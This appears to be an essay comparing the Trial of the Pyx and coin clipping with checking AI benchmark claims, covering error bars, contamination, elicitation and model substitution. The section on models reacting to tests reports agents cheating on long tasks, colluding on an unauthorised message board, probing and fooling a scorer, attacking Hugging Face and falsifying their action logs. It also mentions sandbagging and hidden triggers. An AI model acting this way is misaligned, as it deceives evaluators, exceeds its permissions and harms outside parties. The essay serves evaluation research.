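The pyx held only 41 silver coins. They were about 4 grains short, against a halved allowance of nearly 30. The jury found both the gold and the silver coins within the remedies for weight, count and alloy.

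### Why the remedy was too generous

Stigler thinks the people who designed the trial made a serious statistical mistake. They understood that coins vary and that a sample needs some tolerance, but they set the tolerance for the whole pile by multiplying the tolerance for a single coin by the number of coins. That allows far more than random variation requires.

Random errors partly cancel when coins are weighed together. Suppose each coin is equally likely to be one grain too heavy or one grain too light. Two coins together are then 2 grains too heavy a quarter of the time, 2 grains too light a quarter of the time and exactly right half the time. The pair's typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error, is the square root of 2, or about 1.4 grains. For a hundred coins it is 10 grains, although the largest possible error is 100 grains.

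In general, let:

- n be the number of coins in the pile
- r be the allowance for one coin
- σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of one coin's weight, which is its typical distance from the mint's average

If the errors are independent, meaning that one coin's error doesn't help predict the next coin's, the typical random error of the whole pile is σ × √n. The trial allowed a total error of n × r. As n grows, n × r grows much faster than σ × √n, so a master could make every coin in a large pile slightly light and still expect to pass.

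In 1716 a pound of gold made 44.5 guineas, so half the remedy was 20 ÷ 44.5, or 0.45 grains per guinea. Multiplying this by the number of coins, 2,306, gives an allowance of about 1,036 grains, very nearly the figure in the record. (The few coins of other sizes make almost no difference.) Multiplying it instead by √n, about 48, gives only 22 grains. The shortfall of 849 grains is within the first allowance but almost 40 times the second.

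The 1716 contract set the remedy for a pound of coins, not for one coin, so Stigler's description does not quite fit it. This weakens his criticism but does not refute it. If 20 grains is a fair allowance for one pound, the square-root rule would allow 20 × √51.7, or 144 grains, for the whole pyx. The coins were below standard by nearly six times that amount.

It is easier to see what this meant for a master by asking how light he could safely have made his guineas. Guineas in Newton's time probably had a standard deviation of about 0.75 grains, down from about 1.3 before his improvements. Suppose a master aimed for a weight that was d grains below standard. His pile would be short by n × d, give or take a random error of σ × √n. To pass about 98 times in 100, he needed a margin of two standard deviations:

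d = r − 2σ/√n = 0.45 − (2 × 0.75)/48 = 0.42 grains

He could therefore have deliberately used more than nine-tenths of the allowance with very little risk. If the jury had weighed only one guinea, even an honest master who aimed for exactly the right weight would have failed more than a quarter of the time, because his coin would have been more than 0.45 grains light. This assumes that the errors followed the usual bell curve. Under this rule, a larger sample protected honest and dishonest masters equally well, when it should have made cheating harder.

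### What the 1716 coins can prove

The guineas in the pyx were light by about 0.37 grains on average, or 24 milligrams in a coin of 8.4 grams. Chance can't explain this shortfall. With a standard deviation of 0.75 grains per coin, the random error in the weight of the whole pile would typically be about 36 grains, and the total shortfall was more than twenty times that. Even with the older figure of 1.3 grains, the shortfall would be more than thirteen times the typical error.

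They do not prove that Newton meant the coins to be light, because a gauge set slightly too thin or a faulty balance in the workshop would have made every coin light in the same way. They also do not show exactly how light the rest of the year's coins were. If the whole coinage matched the sample, it was short by about £4,380 worth of gold. A master who deliberately used the whole halved allowance could have raised the shortfall to about £5,350. These sums illustrate how much the rule permitted, and the record contains no evidence that anybody pocketed them.

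Nobody at the trial could have done the calculation properly because, according to Stigler, the square-root rule was unknown until Abraham de Moivre, a mathematician in London, found it for a simple case in 1731.

Switching entirely to the square-root rule would also have been a mistake, because that rule works only for independent errors, and some of a mint's errors affect every coin at once. For example, the two official sets of weights disagreed by 18 grains in 512 ounces, or about 22 grains on a pile the size of the pyx. If the jury had allowed 22 grains in all, an honest master could have used up the entire allowance just by using the other official set. A fairer remedy would have had a small part that grew with n, to cover shared errors, and another part that grew with √n, to cover the scatter between coins. It would still have been far below 1,034 grains, unless the mint's tools were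 much less accurate than its weights.

### The remedy for other coins

Newton also scaled the allowance with the number of coins in a draft on quarter guineas, published by The Newton Project. He pointed out that the mint could not size such small pieces as exactly as larger ones, so he added half a grain to the remedy for every four quarter guineas in the pound. At 178 to the pound, this adds about 22 grains to the existing 40. He was right that small coins need more tolerance relative to their size, but his addition has the same fault as the original remedy because it grows in proportion to the number of coins.

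He also limited the extra allowance to shortfalls that happened "by Casualty, Otherwise not", because he wanted to forgive accidents and punish intent. A jury that knew the square-root rule could have done much of what he wanted by separating random scatter from a consistent bias, but his draft gave the jury no way to do this.

By 1848 the mint had much better data. HistData's *Trial of the Pyx*, the documentation for a historical dataset, describes examiners that year sorting 10,000 sovereigns from ten bags by how far each coin was from standard. The remedy had fallen to 12 grains on the pound, or 0.256 grains for a sovereign. Multiplying that by the thousand coins in a bag gives an allowance of 256 grains, while the square-root rule gives 8. The tolerance for each coin was therefore much tighter than in Newton's day, but multiplying it by the number of coins would still have let a dishonest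 master exploit almost as large a share of it.

The examiners had chosen four of the bags as near the standard, three as below it and three as above it. One would expect whole bags to differ if coins made together shared some of their errors, although the labels alone don't show how much they differed. Anyone with such figures could have measured the scatter within bags and the systematic differences between them, and set a separate allowance for each.

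### Who gained from light coins

A loose test matters most when someone profits from it, and the masters of the mint were the obvious candidates. Stigler mentions "a limited amount of evidence" that they gradually learned how light they could make the coins. The English testified that the French did this, and Stigler suspects the French believed the same of the English.

English masters may have had less to gain than the arithmetic suggests. Newton's *Query regarding the master's liability for pyx trial results* describes how the accounts for silver formerly worked. The master made 62 shillings from each pound, gave 60 to whoever had supplied the silver and paid 2 to the crown. If the trial found more than 62 shillings in a pound of coins, because the coins were light, the master owed the crown the surplus. If it found less, the crown owed him the difference. A master who made every coin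 a little light and passed the trial would therefore still have owed the crown the gain that the trial revealed.

A later change in the law gave the supplier the full 62 shillings but left the old rule in force. Newton asked how both could apply, and by then it was no longer clear who should have the surplus.

For gold, the gain could go to the supplier. A mint paper published by The Newton Project adds up the average lightness of the whole coinage of 1736 and calls it "a profit to the bank" of £54 18s 4d. This was presumably the Bank of England, which brought in gold and received coins by weight. If the guineas were slightly light, it got more of them for each pound of gold and could spend each one at full value. The sum is much smaller than the thousands of pounds implied by the 1716 figures, so either the mint had become more accurate or it was making far fewer coins.

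French masters had a clearer motive. Gandal and Sussman subtitled their article *Tickling the tolerance in medieval France*, which means keeping coins as poor as the rules allowed. They see the French coinage as valuable to the public and maintained by a sophisticated bureaucracy that the crown built for the purpose. But the crown fined masters by a measure of fineness that favoured them, and so made money from poor coins.

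A fine can fail to deter when the measurement favours the person being fined. Suppose a master leaves out 10 parts of silver per thousand. The assayers measure generously and find only 6 parts missing, so the crown fines him the value of those 6 and he keeps the value of the other 4. The crown is 6 parts better off than if he had used the full amount of silver, and the people who hold the coins lose all 10.

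The numbers and the exact rule here are made up, but the incentives are those that Gandal and Sussman describe. The fine divided the missing silver between the master and the crown. More accurate assaying would have removed the master's share, and with it his reason to make poor coins, so the crown would have lost its income from the fines.

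## Testing a sealed model's claimed capabilities

Suppose a developer announces that its sealed model scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 programming problems. Outsiders can give the model the same 200 problems and count how many it solves, much as the jury at the Trial of the Pyx weighed the coins itself instead of accepting the mint's figures.

### Repeating the developer's test

An outside check has four steps.

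1. Obtain access. The outsider opens an API account, requests an exact dated version of the model and notes the date. Developers withdraw old versions, and then nobody can repeat the test. Michaelov and colleagues mention two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers had compared and that are no longer available. The outsider also has to assume that the model answering is the one the developer tested.

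2. Run the tasks. The outsider needs to know which prompts and tools the developer gave the model, how long it had and how many attempts it got. Engineers call the software that controls all this a harness. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, so two scores may not be comparable.

3. Score the answers. For a programming problem, the scorer usually runs the model's code against a set of tests. Scorers can be faulty too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions through a widely used scoring program, which marked only about 70% of them correct. With that fault, a model that solved 80% of the problems might have scored 56%. They helped the program's developers fix it. Putting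 reference solutions through the scorer does the same job as an assayer's check sample, and it costs almost nothing.

4. Compare the two scores, allowing for chance.

### How much two runs can differ by chance

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Michaelov and colleagues note that the APIs of closed models don't let users switch this variation off completely.

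Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that scores 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The chance error is less than two standard errors about 95% of the time, so the true figure probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. As with the coins in the pyx, precision improves only with the square root of the number sampled, so halving the error would take 800 questions.

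This error is right for predicting how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, but it is too large for checking the developer's figure, because the developer and the outsider used the same 200 questions. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

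Suppose the model always solves 140 of 200 problems, always fails 20 and has an even chance on the other 40. It solves 160 on average, or 80%, but only its results on those 40 vary between runs. The standard error of one run is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 problems, or 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or 2.2 points.

If the outsider gets 74%, the 6-point gap is nearly three times the difference expected from chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. An outsider who used 2.8 points for each run would have expected a difference of about 4 points and might have accepted the developer's claim. That allowance is too generous, like the remedy at the pyx.

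The outsider has to run each problem several times to find out which ones are uncertain. The repeats also make the score more precise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems, and averaging four answers to each problem halves the score's variance (the square of its standard error). Even unlimited repeats can remove only two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of problems.

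Independent runs sometimes come close to the published score. Tabbit, a software company's website, lists a reported score of 88.3% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. Backboard, another software company, paid $28.72 in model fees to run Kimi K3 on 89 tasks, and the model solved 81, or 91.0%.

The 2.7-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points for Backboard's score. But the result is only weak confirmation, because it would have fit a claim of 86% almost as well. Backboard made one attempt at each task, while an official submission needs at least five, and it warned that Kimi's results vary noticeably between runs. Kimi K3 is also not sealed, since its developer publishes the weights and outsiders can keep a fixed copy to test.

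### Questions as a sample

The jury at the pyx had to worry about differences between coins. Copies of a model with the same weights are identical, so testing one copy is enough, provided the developer serves those weights to everyone. But the possible inputs are unlimited, and a benchmark covers only a few of them.

Miller's formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a huge pool of similar ones. In practice, benchmark makers use whatever questions they can find or write. SWE-bench Verified was until recently the standard test of programming skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how experts selected its 500 problems from 1,699 candidates. The problems all come from 12 open-source Python projects, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can repair, for example, a bank's forty-year-old accounting system.

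The selection of questions can also favour one model over another. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that this puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. In their extreme example, two models each solve half of all tasks. A test built only from tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%, however many tasks it contained.

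Similar questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller calculated that the standard error of one model's DROP score was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages, which means the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. A mint had the same problem with coins from one batch, since a faulty gauge could make them all too light.

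According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance recommends that evaluators state the uncertainty of a score and not generalise from a benchmark beyond its intended scope. Both recommendations are sensible, but while an outsider can calculate the uncertainty, they have to argue that a conclusion falls within the benchmark's scope.

### Answers in the training data

A benchmark measures skill only if the model hasn't already learned the answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Researchers call it contamination when test questions end up in the training data, whether by accident or on purpose.

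Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark. It gets the memorised half right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 80%. In general, if c is the share it has memorised and p is its success rate on new problems:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × p

Adding more questions doesn't correct for contamination. On 20,000 problems with the same degree of contamination, the standard error falls to 0.28 points but the expected score is still 80%, so the tester becomes very confident in a score that is 20 points too high. Repeating the test doesn't correct the error either, just as Ercker's double assay could not reveal silver in the lead.

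Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a benchmark of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost none.

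These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so memorization was about the only way they could improve. A much larger model might learn something general from the same problems, which would make its score less misleading. The experiment still shows that a model can reproduce correct solutions without being able to solve a slightly different problem.

It also suggests a way to detect memorisation. Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how often they pick a less probable word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, presumably because one wrong word can disrupt a recited solution. Outsiders could try this on a sealed model if its API lets them change the temperature, but large models may not behave the same way.

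For large commercial models, the best evidence of contamination is their ability to recite the test. In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 rounds of questions for each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem text for some of the tasks. Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

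This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to measure the increase for four base models, which have been trained on general text but not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although these were not in the input.

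The worst was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and copied the misspelling "examble" in one of them. The researchers then recalculated every score, counting each leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. Two of the others lost less than two points.

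The corrected figure shows how much of ERNIE's score came from leaked questions, which are no longer evidence of ability. On HumanEval, the score fell from 100% to 3.7% because 96.3% of the questions had leaked. ERNIE might have solved many of those unaided, so the corrected figure is not an estimate of what it can do. Even the leaked share is hard to establish for a sealed model, because the developer controls whether outsiders can make the model keep generating text after its answer.

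### Testing with fresh questions

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score holds. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes the classic 2019 study, in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Image-recognition programs scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can help tell which of two models is better even when its absolute scores are unreliable.

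That is somewhat useful to a researcher choosing between methods, but of little use to a customer who needs a model that really solves 80% of a certain kind of problem. The ranking can also change, as it did for ERNIE.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recall an early comparison that used problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The sample was small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The recent problems might have been harder, though hardly by enough to account for all of it.

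In 2026 the same issue came up with much stronger models. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation, because an audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

Another benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the makers never contributed their solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, scored zero on DeepSWE. It suggested that contamination may have inflated some mid-range models' scores. But DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder. GPT-5.5, the leader at the time,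 scored only 70%, so a weaker model might have scored zero even if contamination had not inflated its SWE-Bench Pro score.

To separate difficulty from familiarity, a tester can make small changes to tasks that models already do well. MaxxBench does this with 89 of the DeepSWE tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions under the same harness:

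| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

Kimi's drop is about two and a half times the standard error, even treating the two sets of tasks as separate samples, so it is probably not due to chance. An outsider who repeated only the original tasks would have recorded 83.8% and found nothing wrong.

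The cause is less clear. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the developer's training suited the particular tasks better than it suited programming in general. This can happen even if the training data contains no test questions, for instance if a developer trains on many similar tasks. Some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Whatever the causes, by November 2026 a score on tasks written to resist contamination had become a poor guide to performance on nearly identical ones.

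### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can check a public benchmark's questions and repeat the test, but developers can also train on them. Keeping the benchmark private makes cheating harder, but outsiders must then trust whoever runs it. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose live questions are secret but whose specifications and validation studies are public.

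SAT questions are easier to keep secret than questions used to test a sealed model, because a student remembers a few at most after the exam. An evaluator using an API has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer can record it. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but could pay experts to write them. A question is therefore fully secret only the first time someone uses it on that developer's model.

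One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to generate new ones automatically. The researchers hid part of each question they tested and asked three leading models to fill it in, reasoning that a model can reliably guess certain details only if it has seen them before. The models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks. They still got some right, and the researchers suspect that patterns in the questions let the models infer the hidden parts.

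Another option is to bring the model to the questions. NIST has long tested face-recognition software on images vendors never see, and it publishes the results. In July, NIST (2026) launched a similar voluntary programme for AI models more generally, which tests them on hidden data in an environment NIST controls. This protects the questions much better than testing through an API does, but the developer has to agree to hand the model over or install it somewhere the evaluator trusts.

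Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner of a private benchmark decides what goes into it, who may take it and how to score it, and outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or favourable selection. They propose that examiners publish cryptographic hashes of the questions and answers before the test and reveal a random selection afterwards. If the revealed questions match the hashes, the examiner can't have swapped them after seeing how a favoured model did. Neither the examiner nor the developer alone could then tamper with the test, which is roughly what the two keys to the pyx achieved.

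A hash can't show that the questions were good or fair, so Wohnig and colleagues also want other experts to review each question after it is retired. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) similarly wants every coding leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

### What a failed test shows

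A model may fail a test only because the tester asked badly, so the result depends on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, more time or further training.

The measured effect of scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) varies a lot. CodeSOTA's *Is SWE-bench Verified Contaminated?* reports that the same model solved 81% of the benchmark's problems with scaffolding and 69% without. Tabbit lists Kimi K3's score on DeepSWE as 67.5% with one scaffold and 67.3% with another. The second gap may be so small because both runs used working scaffolds, while the first comparison included a run with none.

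Elicitation mattered much more when researchers were looking for something a model doesn't normally mention. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list those instructions, the model included all four voice ranges that the hidden tests check.

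A music textbook could have supplied those ranges, so this example alone proves little. But the researchers repeated the exercise across the benchmark and used an automatic judge to find rules that the model could not have read in its instructions. While the model was working on the tasks, such rules turned up in 9 of 63 (14%). When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, such rules turned up in 34 of 66 (52%). An evaluator who had only watched the model work would have missed most of them.

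An outsider can test a developer's claim that a model can do at least a certain amount by setting it fresh tasks, and enough successes confirm the claim. If the model falls short of the claimed score, the developer can always reply that the outsider elicited its capabilities badly. This is a good reason to make developers publish their harnesses along with their scores.

A claim about the upper limit of a model's abilities, such as that it can't break into a well-defended computer, is much harder to test. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts and all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> = 0.05), so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1%. But it could still be 0.1%, in which case all 300 attempts would fail 74% of the time, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed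 about ten times.

Even that limit applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the evaluators used. It does not cover what the model could do with a better harness, with many copies working together, or after further training by someone who had stolen its weights.

Failed attempts to elicit an ability are still evidence. If skilled evaluators with generous access spend months trying and find no trace of the ability, a casual user is unlikely to find it soon afterward. But evaluators have to describe their effort when they state this conclusion, and the conclusion gets weaker as elicitation methods improve.

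### When the model responds to the test

Unlike a coin, a model can react to being tested, because its output depends on its input, which often contains signs of a test. While working on a SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a detail from the software's release notes and wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This gave it a reason to include a feature that the problem statement had not asked for.

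In that case, recognising the test helped the model to pass honestly, or nearly so. Models also cheat. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of a report by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. Such runs are not evidence of the ability under test. The summary also mentions that Anthropic, in a system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), described an agent that widened a margin of error to make a cheated solution look plausible to a human reviewer. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. These are individual observations and don't show how often models recognise tests in general.

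The most elaborate example is from July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proved it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

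Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify improperly obtained flags, so they put great effort into finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

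About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the main motive was apparently to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the flags the agents already had would have earned passing scores. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have credited the agents with breaking into software that they could not have broken into. An evaluator has to read the records to catch this, and even those were not completely reliable.

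METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long records, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR stated that it had noted wherever anything important to its conclusions was missing. The finer judgements matter little to whether the message board existed and roughly how large it was, but they matter more to the figures for motives and categories of message.

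The incident is also relevant to how evaluators should elicit dangerous abilities, because testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what the same models could do as a group. METR found that the agents reached some results together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

In July the agents were trying to score higher than they deserved. A model could also deliberately underperform, so that evaluators conclude it lacks an ability it has, or contain harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which an ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to include.

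## Clipped coins, substituted models and other changes after testing

The jury at the Trial of the Pyx examined only coins that had never left the mint, so it could not detect silver lost in circulation. A shilling could pass the trial, leave the mint at full weight and lose a quarter of its silver within a few years.

### How England's silver coins lost half their weight

Newton and the Mint's *Of the several methods taken to corrupt & diminish our Coins*, an unsigned manuscript of about 1700, describes how clipping and filing coins for their silver grew out of control in late seventeenth-century England.

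Its author partly blames the mint. Hand-struck coins varied so much that a new shilling could hold anything from 10 to 14 pence worth of silver. A clipper could trim a heavy shilling to the weight of a light one, and nobody could tell it had been clipped. Many coins were not round, so trimming the corners made them look better.

By about 1680, people had noticed that clipped coins passed as readily as whole ones. In 1694 and 1695, many shillings in the markets held only 7 to 9 pence worth of silver. Most crowns, which passed for 60 pence, held less than 20. Coins came back within a few weeks to the clippers, who clipped them again. Sixpences were clipped less for a while, because a small, thin coin gave little silver for the work.

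The Excise Office, which collected taxes on goods, recorded the weights of bags that each held £100 in silver coin. At the legal standard, a bag should have weighed 32.26 troy pounds.

| Date | Average weight of a £100 bag (troy pounds) | Share of the legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| July 1686 | 28.6 | 89% |
| July 1689 | 27.1 | 84% |
| July 1692 | 23.5 | 73% |
| July 1694 | 19.4 | 60% |
| July 1695 | 16.3 | 51% |
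| April 1696 | 14.5 | 45% |

Each average comes from only five bags, and the bags differed a lot. In April 1696 they weighed between 12.7 and 17.1 pounds. Taxpayers had good reason to pay with their worst coins, so the coins in circulation may have been somewhat better than the averages. But the bags included some newer machine-made coins, so the older ones must have been worse than the averages. Neither effect is likely to explain a fall from 89% to 45% in ten years.

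Ordinary wear explains very little of the loss. The author cites an estimate that a crown lost one grain every seven years, or about 3% of its weight in a century. On £5 million of circulating silver, that comes to roughly £1,500 a year. He puts the annual loss from clipping and light counterfeits after 1689 at between £200,000 and £300,000.

Parliament passed an act against clipping that fined people £10 for every 20 shillings' worth of heavy coins they exchanged for light ones, but by then few of the old coins were whole. Someone had to bear the loss, and the University of Oxford's *Recoinage Theories* describes the argument that followed. In 1695 William Lowndes, the Secretary of the Treasury, proposed raising the face value of silver coins. The philosopher John Locke wanted to keep the old standard. Parliament sided with Locke and ordered the mint to melt down and reissue all the silver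 coin.

### Edges, scales and money changers

The English mint already had a defence against clipping. Since the 1660s it had regularly made coins by machine, with an even thickness and lettering or ridges around the edge. Clipping such a coin removes some of these markings, so anyone who takes it can see the damage without a balance or a touchstone. Bignon and Dutu (2014) write in *Coin Assaying and Commodity Money* that clipping was pervasive until edges were invented.

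An intact edge shows that nobody has cut the coin, but it doesn't show the coin's fineness. It also protects only the coins that have it. The old hammered shillings circulated beside the new ones at the same value until the recoinage, so people kept clipping the old ones.

Before coins had marked edges, a careful trader could take them by weight or go to a money changer. Money changers exchanged large coins for small ones, bought up coins that the ruler had withdrawn and supplied the mints with metal. Dutu reports in *Moneychangers, Private Information and Gresham's Law in Late Medieval Europe* that training in Paris took three years and that a newcomer also needed good references. Bruges had 20 changers in 1308 and Toulouse had 84 in 1337. Historians estimate that an assay cost 0.3% to 1% of the payment, which a merchant settling a large bill could afford.

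Changers could also use their knowledge to cheat, by keeping the heavier of two similar pennies and paying out the lighter one. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century expert on church law, complained that changers weighed coins one by one and melted the heavier ones. In 1476 a court prosecuted Raoul Bricheteau, a goldsmith in Poitiers, for clipping gold crowns, found that he did it habitually, and still gave him the papers he needed to change money. Much of the evidence is accusations like these, so nobody knows how common the practice was. Dutu cites one historian who thought the changers of Bruges were too rich to take the risk.

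Changers lost this advantage when everyone knew which coins were worse. Between 1184 and 1210, two similar pennies circulated around Rome, one from Provins in France and a local imitation with slightly less silver. The difference was under 4% and publicly known, and merchants could set their own exchange rate. By 1190 they were giving three Roman pennies for two from Provins, which discounted the Roman penny by about a third, far more than the missing silver justified.

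### Why cheap assays did not end clipping

Bignon and Dutu built a mathematical model to explain why people kept clipping coins when assays were affordable. In the model, each buyer holds one coin, either heavy or light, and the seller can tell which it is with probability θ. A buyer can pay for an assay that proves the coin's quality.

Some people clip coins hoping that sellers will mistake them for heavy ones. Assaying can stop this if holders of heavy coins have them certified, because sellers will then assume that any uncertified coin is light.

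Other people clip because the coin is worth more than they want to spend. Suppose that buying q units of goods gives the buyer √q units of satisfaction, and giving up a coin that buys q takes away q units. The gain from spending the coin is √q − q. For a coin that buys 0.5 units of goods, the gain is 0.21. If the buyer clips the coin so that it buys 0.25 units, the gain rises to 0.25, and the buyer can also sell the clippings. The buyer gains from clipping even if everyone can see that the coin is short, so an assay makes no difference. Medieval people cut pennies into halves and quarters for a similar reason when the mint made no small change.

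The two motives can combine. With the same square-root formula, the model implies that the most profitable clipped coin buys θ²/4 units of goods, where θ is the probability that a seller recognises a clipped coin. That is 0.25 units if sellers always recognise one and 0.0625 if they do so half the time, so people clip much more heavily when coins are hard to judge.

In the model, exposing bad coins can also leave people worse off on average. Suppose half the coins are heavy and buy 0.36 units of goods when recognised, half are light and buy 0.04, and a buyer's satisfaction is the square root of the quantity bought. If sellers can't tell the coins apart, every coin buys the average, 0.20 units, and every buyer gets √0.20 ≈ 0.45 units of satisfaction. Once holders of heavy coins certify them, half the buyers get 0.6 and half get 0.2, an average of 0.40 before the assay fee. Holders of heavy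 coins still certify them because each gains by doing so.

However, certification makes people better off if they had been hoarding heavy coins because sellers would not accept them at full value. It then makes new trades possible. Certification also makes people better off when it replaces a situation in which everyone clips coins.

The model is a poor guide to the 1690s, however, because it mostly treats clipping as a one-time event. The damage in England came from people clipping the same coins repeatedly, and an early warning could have limited it. The manuscript's author thought recoining in 1689 would have saved more than £2 million.

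### How a model can change after testing

The argument for not exposing bad coins is weaker when applied to AI models. Someone who takes a clipped shilling can usually spend it at face value, but a customer who gets a bad answer from a substituted model bears the loss. Many customers are happy with a cheaper, weaker model, but a company can sell them one honestly, under that model's own name.

The company that answers a customer's request may be the model's developer, a host that runs published model weights on its own computers, or a reseller that passes requests on to another company's API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to save money by serving something other than the advertised model.

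The company can substitute a smaller model, such as one with 70 billion weights instead of 405 billion. It can also keep the model but store its weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. Storing 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, and half that at 8 bits. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, so the change is hard to notice.

A more cautious cheat could substitute only some of the time, for example by sending one request in ten to the cheaper model. A host may also divert requests for an innocent reason, such as overloaded computers. A developer can also update its own model without changing the name, as happened with the GPT models whose scores on prime numbers changed greatly in three months. Earlier test results no longer describe the new version, even if it is better.

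### What customers of resellers received

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer leading models in countries where the developers don't sell them. By searching the published code of academic projects, they found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used. They audited three of the services and tried eight models through each, which made 24 endpoints. (An endpoint is an address at which a particular model answers requests.)

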